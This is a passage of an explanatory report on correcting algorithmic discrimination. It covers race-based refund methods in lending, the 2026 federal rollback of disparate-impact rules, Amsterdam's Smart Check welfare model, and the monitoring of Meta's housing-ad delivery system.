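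The lender could pay $200 to everyone whose probability of being a member is at least 0.5. That would reach 1,900 members but miss 700, and it would also pay 1,100 nonmembers. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 would reduce the payments to nonmembers to 100 but miss 1,700 members.

It could instead multiply each payment by the borrower's probability, paying $180, $100 or $20. The total would be exactly $520,000. But no member would be fully repaid, and 700 would get only $20. About 47% of the money would go to people who lost nothing.

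Self-certification means asking borrowers whether they belong to the group. Suppose the lender writes to all 10,000, half the members reply, and 2% of the others wrongly claim to be members. The lender would pay 1,300 members and 148 other people. About 90% of the payments would go to the right people, but half the victims would get nothing because they did not reply.

A combined method could pay the 1,000 borrowers at 0.9 automatically and send forms to the rest. With the same response rates, it would reach 1,750 members.

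| Method | Members paid | Others paid | Money to members | Money to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 1,900 | 1,100 | $380,000 | $220,000 |
| Payments scaled by probability | 2,600 | 7,400 | $276,000 | $244,000 |
| Self-certification | 1,300 | 148 | $260,000 | $29,600 |
| Automatic at 0.9, forms for the rest | 1,750 | 246 | $350,000 | $49,200 |

The combined method looks best here, but that depends on the response rate. If 80% of members returned the form, self-certification alone would reach 2,080 members and send them $416,000, more than any other method in the table. A lender that relies on forms should therefore send reminders, write in plain language and track the response rate.

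The cutoff can also distort the size of the refund. With a cutoff of 0.5, about 63% of the borrowers the lender labels as members are members, compared with 10% of those it labels as non-members. Because each set contains people from both groups, the measured gap between the sets would be about $107 instead of $200. A lender that used this cutoff both to choose whom to pay and to measure the loss would spend only $320,000 and give each member it reached about half of what they lost. The lender can avoid this error by using the probabilities directly in the calculation, if they are accurate and don't reflect other causes of higher prices.

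The simplest way to avoid guessing anyone's race is to refund everyone who paid above a neutral standard. An auto lender could decide that no markup above 1 percentage point was justified and return the excess to all borrowers. The Dutch government did something similar when it repaid students regardless of background. Refunding everyone would cost the lender more and include white borrowers, who may also have paid too much because dealers had discretion over markups. It could also miss members of the group that faced discrimination if their markups were below 1 point but still higher than those of similar white borrowers.

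### When approving more loans causes harm

A lender that finds a gap in approval rates may want to correct it by approving more people. That helps applicants who can repay, but those who default can end up with fees, a repossessed car and a worse credit record. Approving a loan can therefore leave an applicant worse off, which advancing someone to an interview rarely does.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how lending decisions change a group's average credit score. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, lending raises scores on average only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default needs a repayment chance above 80% to expect a profit.

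| Chance of repaying | Average change in borrower's score | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +41 points | $250 |
| 75% | +19 points | −$250 |
| 60% | −15 points | −$1,000 |

Requiring the lender to approve people with a 75% chance of repaying would cost it money but help those borrowers on average. If the requirement also covered people with a 60% chance, their average credit score would fall. Liu and colleagues found that common fairness rules, including equal approval rates, can harm the group they are meant to protect in cases where maximizing profit wouldn't.

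Their model covered a single round of lending. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* and found that one-step analyses can miss some long-term effects. For example, a borrower whose score rises may qualify for a cheaper loan next time, while one who defaults may be unable to borrow for years.

Experimental evidence also suggests that lenders can be too cautious. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2010) describes a South African lender that gave loans to a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. These applicants ended up better off on average across a wide range of measures, and the loans appeared profitable. The result may not apply to American mortgages, but it is a reason to test what happens to marginal borrowers before assuming that more credit will hurt them.

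A lender that wrongly denied someone should usually make a fair new decision, offering a smaller loan or a longer term if the applicant can no longer afford the original amount. The lender should then track defaults among the newly approved borrowers as well as the approval rate. Correcting an overcharge carries less risk, since a lower payment makes a loan easier to repay.

### The federal credit rules of 2026

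The CFPB writes Regulation B, the main rules for ECOA. Since the 1970s, Regulation B had recognized an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The bureau removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. The bureau now holds that ECOA doesn't prohibit disparate impact. A lender can still break the law by using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, intending to treat people differently.

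If a case like Ally's arose today, the bureau would need evidence that the company or its dealers treated borrowers differently because of race. A gap in markups could help prove that but wouldn't be a violation by itself.

The legal argument against disparate-impact claims under ECOA is based on the law's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that mention the effects of a decision, while ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" listed traits and has no similar language about effects. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies that regulators and courts accepted the effects test for 50 years, during which Congress repeatedly amended the law without changing the test.

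Supporters of the effects test also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The FTC considers that report weak evidence because an earlier Congress passed the key language in 1974. But the 1974 law covered only sex and marital status. When Congress added race in 1976, it reused the same language after the Senate committee had explained how it expected courts to read it. The report therefore deserves more weight for racial discrimination than the FTC gives it. No federal appeals court has decided the question since the Supreme Court set out its current test in 2015.

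#### Credit programs for particular groups

ECOA lets lenders create special purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Under the old rules, a bank could design one for Black home buyers, for example, if it documented the need. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If they use another protected trait, such as age or religion, they need evidence that each participant wouldn't get the credit without the program (Bradley, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). The new limits don't apply to nonprofits' programs.

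In August 2026, seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged special purpose credit programs, according to NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *Federal Agencies Continue Retreat on Special Purpose Credit Programs* reports that this and other withdrawals removed every federal document from 2020 to 2022 that had encouraged the programs.

A for-profit bank can still offer subsidized loans to anyone buying a home in an area it has neglected. Choosing the area for its low incomes or few past loans would be safer than choosing it by racial makeup, since the bureau's new interpretation also covers neutral criteria that a lender adopts to favor a group.

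The new rule also makes it harder to challenge lenders under ECOA for neglecting minority neighborhoods. Regulation B prohibits lenders from discouraging applications on the basis of a protected trait, and regulators had used this prohibition against banks that kept their branches and marketing out of those neighborhoods. The prohibition now covers only words and images that the lender knows or should know suggest it will deny people credit or offer them worse terms because of a protected trait.

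#### The FTC and the bank regulators

On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law. It had used ECOA against car dealers and treated discrimination as an "unfair" business practice under its general consumer-protection law. The FTC still plans to pursue lenders for disparate treatment under ECOA. It also loosened the requirements in three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

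The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also dropped disparate impact from its examinations, as Banking Dive reported. The Justice Department reached the same conclusion as the CFPB in a June 2026 opinion on ECOA, issued days after the department's opinion on employment.

### Where lenders can still face disparate-impact claims

Mortgage lenders have the clearest reason to keep testing for disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but an agency can't overturn the Court's reading of the statute. The act also covers home equity loans and loans to repair a home.

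For car loans, credit cards and student loans, state law matters more. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey are among the states that recognize disparate impact in lending, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

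Massachusetts had already applied its law to an AI lending model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. It also agreed to set up a system for overseeing its models and testing them for unfair results. The state alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at their colleges, and that the company hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. Upstart had drawn similar criticism for its use of college data.

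Two lawsuits could also restore the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the justices may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second challenge in Boston on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

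Borrowers generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so if a court rejects the bureau's interpretation, a lender could face claims in 2031 over loans it makes in 2026. Lenders therefore have a good reason to keep testing for disparities and to save the records needed to calculate refunds.

Lenders should be more careful about voluntarily paying refunds by race. If federal law doesn't treat the disparity as a violation, a borrower left out could argue that the refunds are discriminatory. The 1994 statement warned that treating groups differently is generally illegal even when the motive is good, with exceptions such as a court order to correct past discrimination. Refunding every borrower charged more than a neutral standard avoids most of that risk and doesn't require estimating anyone's race.

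## Approving the correction and checking that it worked

A correction such as a new screen, a round of raises or a set of refunds can look right on old records and still fail when applied to new applicants, employees or borrowers. Before the correction takes effect, the organization should record why it chose that correction and what result it expects. Afterward, it has to check new decisions against the expected result.

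### The approval record

A record from before the change is better evidence than an explanation that the employer puts together after someone sues. Suppose the invented employer has traced its gap to the way the old screen treated breaks in work history. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | What the employer writes down |
|---|---|
| Cause | The old screen marked down breaks in work history, which the job doesn't justify. The gap shrank when the employer re-scored applications without that input. |
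| Options rejected | Candidate X left an impact ratio of 0.75. Candidate Y reached 0.92 but was 2.1 points less accurate than the old screen, and the employer had set a limit of one point before the search. |
| Baseline | Equal selection rates for 2,520 places, which implies about 58 lost jobs and $2.30 million. The estimate falls to 36 jobs and $1.44 million only if a study shows that the corrected screen's remaining gap reflects ability to do the job. |
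| Who gains and loses | Among last year's applicants, 260 people from group B and 100 from group A would gain an interview. Another 80 from B and 280 from A would lose one. |
| Prediction | The screen will advance 27% of group A and 22.5% of group B, with accuracy of about 73.6%. |
| Approval | The name of the person who approved the change, the date, the evidence that person saw, and any objections. |

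The approver learns more from the entry on gains and losses than from the net figure of 180, because the corrected screen changes the result for 720 people, including 80 from the group it is meant to help.

Having a lawyer review the wording of the record seems wiser than leaving out the rejected options. A lawyer might advise the employer to write down less, because claimants could obtain the record, but the audit may already show what the employer knew, and in California the employer's response to the audit can also count as evidence.

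One person should be responsible for approving the correction and have the authority to stop it later. Preferably, this should be someone who didn't build the new screen and whose department won't have to fund the back pay.

### What an automated auditor can do alone

Software can monitor decisions as they arrive, calculate the ratios and prepare a correction. Whether a person should review a step before the software takes it depends mainly on whether the step would change anyone's result and how easily the employer could undo it.

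| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Measuring gaps, re-scoring old applications, building candidate screens, estimating losses | The automated auditor |
| Holding new rejections for a few days | The automated auditor, within limits that a person has set |
| Putting a new screen or cutoff into use | A responsible person |
| Canceling results, paying compensation or taking account of anyone's group | A responsible person with legal advice |

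Pausing a rule is the hardest of these to assign. Software could do it immediately, while a committee could take weeks to meet. For every 1,000 applicants screened in the meantime, the invented employer's old screen advances about 29 fewer people from group B than equal rates would. But an auditor that tests a perfectly fair screen every month at the usual 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. During a pause, applicants would have to wait, or managers would have to choose without the screen, and their choices might be more biased. A short hold on rejections limits these problems. It also leaves existing invitations in place, so nobody loses a result they already have, as the New Haven firefighters did.

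A person should approve the correction, because someone has to choose between conflicting measures of fairness and answer to the people who lose. A person looking at the totals would also probably have questioned the result in Barach's experiment, where automatically reversing flagged decisions would have cut approvals by about half. Human approval has weaknesses, though. Managers can put off an expensive correction or approve whatever the computer recommends, and the doctors who reviewed the health care algorithm's referrals corrected very little of its bias. Some people would therefore give the software more power, since a fixed rule at least works the same way every time. Whoever approves the correction, a separate team or program should check whether it worked, because if the program that designed it also grades it, any flaw in its measure will affect both steps.

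The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes one form of human approval, which Amsterdam planned for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. These steps prevented the model from rejecting anyone by itself, but didn't guarantee that it would choose the right people to investigate.

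### Testing on fresh decisions

The invented employer chose its corrected screen using old applications, so the screen still has to be tested on people who apply later. If the selection rates exactly match the employer's prediction of 27% and 22.5%, the impact ratio will be 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule regardless of how many people apply. The result of the significance test, however, depends on the number of applicants.

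If chance alone separated the groups, both would have the overall selection rate of 25.2%. With 6,000 applicants from group A and 4,000 from group B, the standard deviation of the gap between their rates would be

√(0.252 × 0.748 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) = 0.0089, or 0.89 percentage points.

The actual gap of 4.5 points is about 5.1 standard deviations (4.5 ÷ 0.89). With 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the same gap would be about 1.6 standard deviations (4.5 ÷ 2.8). Having a tenth as many applicants makes the standard deviation √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

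| | 1,000 applicants | 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 95% range for the gap | −0.9 to 9.9 points | 2.8 to 6.2 points |
| 95% range for the ratio | 0.67 to 1.04 | 0.78 to 0.89 |

The smaller test is still useful. The old gap was 12 points, so a range that ends at 9.9 is good evidence that the correction narrowed it. But the result is also consistent with a ratio of 0.67, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

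"Stop testing when the gap is no longer significant" is a poor stopping rule because the employer can satisfy it by testing fewer people. If the true gap is 4.5 points and the employer tests each batch of 1,000 applicants separately, the first batch has about a 64% chance of showing no significant gap. The chance that at least one of the first three batches shows no significant gap is about 95%. Yet if ten batches each show a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, the gap in the combined results is 5.1 standard deviations. Splitting the results by month or office can hide a gap in the same way.

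Stopping as soon as the ratio passes 0.80 is no better. With 1,000 applicants, a screen whose true ratio is 0.83 would fall below 0.80 by chance about 36% of the time, and a worse screen could pass by chance.

Under a better rule, the employer sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and ends close monitoring only when the whole 95% range is below it. If the limit were seven points and the measured gap stayed at 4.5, the employer would need about 4,700 applicants to meet this rule. The employer should fix the number of applicants beforehand or use a method designed for repeated checks, because checking repeatedly increases the likelihood of passing by chance. Meeting the limit is a reason to test less closely, but it doesn't show that the job justifies the remaining gap.

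A separate rule should cover when to withdraw the correction. The employer might do so if the new hires perform clearly worse than predicted, or if the gap returns to its old size. The rule should also specify what will replace the screen, because going back to the old one would bring back the problem.

The employer needs to track the results through hiring, which takes longer. If managers still hire one in five, they will hire 324 people from group A and 180 from group B out of 10,000 applicants. The ratio is again 0.83, but the gap is only about 2.0 standard deviations because so few people get jobs. With 1,000 applicants it would be about 0.6, so a small company may learn very little from a year of hiring.

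### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city's investigators could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

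The city's team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but did not use sex, age or nationality. The team then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organization, obtained the model's code and asked the city to run further tests. The original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones (17.68% versus 13.70%). It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By contrast, the city's caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

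The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Measuring the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly would have shown the opposite disparity, with 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for the others.

#### Reweighting the data

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contains 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The team could count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among people who didn't need investigation, it would count each Western person as 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25. Half of each group in the weighted data would then need investigation, so the model would be less likely to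 rely on facts that merely revealed nationality.

This worked on the old applications. The model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included people on benefits, did not. Its criticism had persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Members of the elected city council did not learn of the pilot until the month it was due to start.

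#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. (The city's register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.) The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

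The 22% figure alone doesn't show whether chance could explain the difference. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be about 1.4 standard deviations. If those rates had been 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be about 2.1 standard deviations.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the model's cutoff too low, which would explain the extra flags. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cutoff could have fixed the over-flagging, but a low cutoff doesn't readily explain why the bias changed direction.

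In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was the right decision even if some of the new bias was due to chance. A wrongful flag could expose someone to an intrusive investigation, and the model lacked the accuracy that was supposed to justify that risk. More testing that didn't affect applicants might still have been worthwhile.

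But the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. An approval record that named the fallback and its known faults would have made the report harder to postpone.

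The public Algorithm Register marks Amsterdam's model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists the expected gains in fairness and accuracy and doesn't mention the pilot's results.

### Untested groups and drift

Reweighting also affected people the city hadn't checked for bias. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the difference grew after the correction. The city said it hadn't considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that the model could become fairer to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

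The same thing could happen at the invented employer. Suppose half of each group are women, and the corrected screen has these selection rates:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Group B | 17% | 28% | 22.5% |

The ratio of advancement rates between groups A and B is 0.83. Overall, the screen advances 24.8% of women and 25.6% of men, a ratio of 0.97. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but women in group B advance at 57% of the rate for women in group A.

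Testing every possible combination of characteristics would produce false alarms and many groups too small to judge. The employer can start with the people the change is most likely to affect. If the change altered how the screen treats breaks in work history, those people include parents, people who care for relatives and people who have been ill.

A correction can also become less effective because of drift, which is a change over time in the people a model scores, in the model itself, or in how well its inputs predict the outcome. Suppose half of group B's applicants come through a job board and half through a local college. The corrected screen advances 30% of the job board applicants and 15% of the college applicants, so group B's overall rate is 22.5%. If three-quarters come through the college next year and the screen stays the same, group B's rate falls to 18.75% and the impact ratio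 falls to 0.69.

Chien and colleagues list tracking such changes as an open research problem. An employer can repeat the test on a fixed schedule and whenever it advertises in new places, changes the job or receives a model update. It can also keep scoring new applications with the old screen, without using the results. If both screens' ratios fall together, the cause is more likely to be a change in the applicants than a fault in the correction.

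### Meta's housing advertisements

Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to correct a disparity in who saw housing ads, under government supervision. Even when an advertiser chooses a neutral audience, Meta's software selects which members of it see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that this software showed housing ads unequally by race and sex, violating the Fair Housing Act.

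Meta settled within a week. It agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case. It also had to build a new system for delivering the ads. If the government found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go to court.

#### How the system works

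The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. It works in four steps:

1. Meta estimates each group's share of the eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on its platforms. It weights people by how many ads they saw in the past 30 days.
2. Once the ad is running, the system measures each group's share of the ad's impressions. An impression is one showing of the ad to one person.
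3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% and 60% of the impressions, the result is (10 + 10) ÷ 2, or 10%. The settlement calls this figure the variance.
4. If the variance is too high, the system changes the ad's bids to make it more likely to reach some people and less likely to reach others.

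The bids matter because ads compete in an auction for each chance to appear. An ad's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a rating for quality. Suppose an ad bids $2, the chance of a response is 5% and the quality rating is 0.02. Its score is 0.12, so it loses to an ad that scores 0.13. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the score rises to 0.14 and the ad wins.

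Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race with BISG, the method that the CFPB used for Ally's borrowers. The part of the system that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance, but doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

#### The targets and the reviewer's results

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing ads had to meet each limit:

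| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. In one period, 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions met the 10% limit for race and 58.8% met the 5% limit. Both results were slightly above the targets and exactly matched Meta's own figures. The narrow margins might mean that Meta tuned the system to the targets, or that the parties had set the targets close to what the system could achieve.

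The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guidehouse recalculated totals that Meta had supplied. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no ads of its own and received no information on costs.

The Justice Department scheduled its oversight of Meta to last until June 27, 2026. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the last of them revised in December 2024. The page therefore doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting its targets during roughly the last year and a half of the scheduled oversight.

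#### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary customers. They ran 36 pairs of ads with a budget of $20 each, labeling one ad in every pair as a housing ad to turn the system on. They advertised things like golf, hair products and colleges instead of housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that don't carry the label.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the variance with the system was below 5%. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience by averaging the ads that used the system. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been, but the change in who saw the ads is still clear.

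The system also reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. These figures don't depend on the estimated audience. They could partly reflect competition from other advertisers, since the researchers showed the two ads in each pair to different sets of people to keep the ads from bidding against each other.

In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it with the system on. This leveling down was avoidable. When the researchers split the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the ads generally reached more people in every group than they did with the system on, for the same money. Meta would probably have to split the budget itself, because the settlement bars it from letting housing advertisers target people by protected traits.

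Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but the correction was much weaker there, where Meta had no settlement targets to meet. In a smaller test with the hair product ad, the audience was 43% to 44% Black when the ad carried the housing label, 55% to 60% with a job or credit label, and 60% to 65% with no label.

### Meeting the target without fixing the problem

A numerical target also tells the organization what it can neglect. Imana and colleagues describe several ways to satisfy the Meta settlement without giving more people a chance to see housing ads:

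- **Repetition.** The targets count impressions instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
- **Leaving out the largest ads.** Up to 19% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions can miss the 10% limit for race. In a sample of political ads on Meta, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions.
- **Leveling down.** Nothing in the targets stops the total audience from shrinking.

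The researchers don't show that Meta deliberately exempted large ads. They recommend counting people instead of impressions and setting separate targets for large and small ads.

The hypothetical employer could game its own target just as easily by inviting 180 people from group B whom managers are unlikely to hire. That would raise the ratio at the screen from 0.60 to 0.83. But if managers hired one in twenty of those 180 and one in five of everyone else invited, group B would get 153 jobs and group A 324, for a ratio among hires of 0.71.

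This can happen without the employer intending it, because any search that compares many models by one measure will tend to favor models that happen to score well because of the measure's flaws. One protection is to keep some measures out of the search and use them only for the later test. These could include hires, job performance and the number of people in each group who are better off. Another protection is to let an outsider send in matched applications, much as Imana and colleagues bought their own ads.

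### What settlements have required

Most corrections that come out of legal disputes are harder to check than Meta's. Of the 15 US enforcement actions that Chien and colleagues reviewed, six had clearly settled by May 2025. The review describes a seventh, over mortgages from Navy Federal Credit Union, as settled in one passage and ongoing in another. Five were still pending, two had been closed or dismissed, and the Apple Card investigation had found no deliberate discrimination.

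The review describes the corrections in four of the settlements. The last column below is a judgment based on those descriptions and on the Meta case.

| Company | Required correction | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A new system for delivering housing ads | Results against published targets, using Meta's data |
| SafeRent | Changes to how it screens tenants with housing vouchers | Whether the screening changed, but not easily whether more voucher holders found homes |
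| Rite Aid | Safeguards and a five-year ban on facial recognition, which the FTC said often misidentified Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers | Whether its stores use the technology |
| Allstate | A new algorithm for pricing insurance | Very little, because the settlement documents don't describe how Allstate developed it |

In Chien and colleagues' account of 15 cases, only Meta's settlement includes a measure of whether the disparity shrank. They didn't count how many settlements let outsiders verify the results, and 15 cases are too few to give a reliable rate. A ban is easy to verify, and may be the best remedy for a tool that a company can do without. A promise to replace an algorithm is much weaker unless the agreement also specifies what to measure, who will supply the data and who will test it. Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so it would have had to estimate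 race to find out whether its new prices had narrowed the gap.
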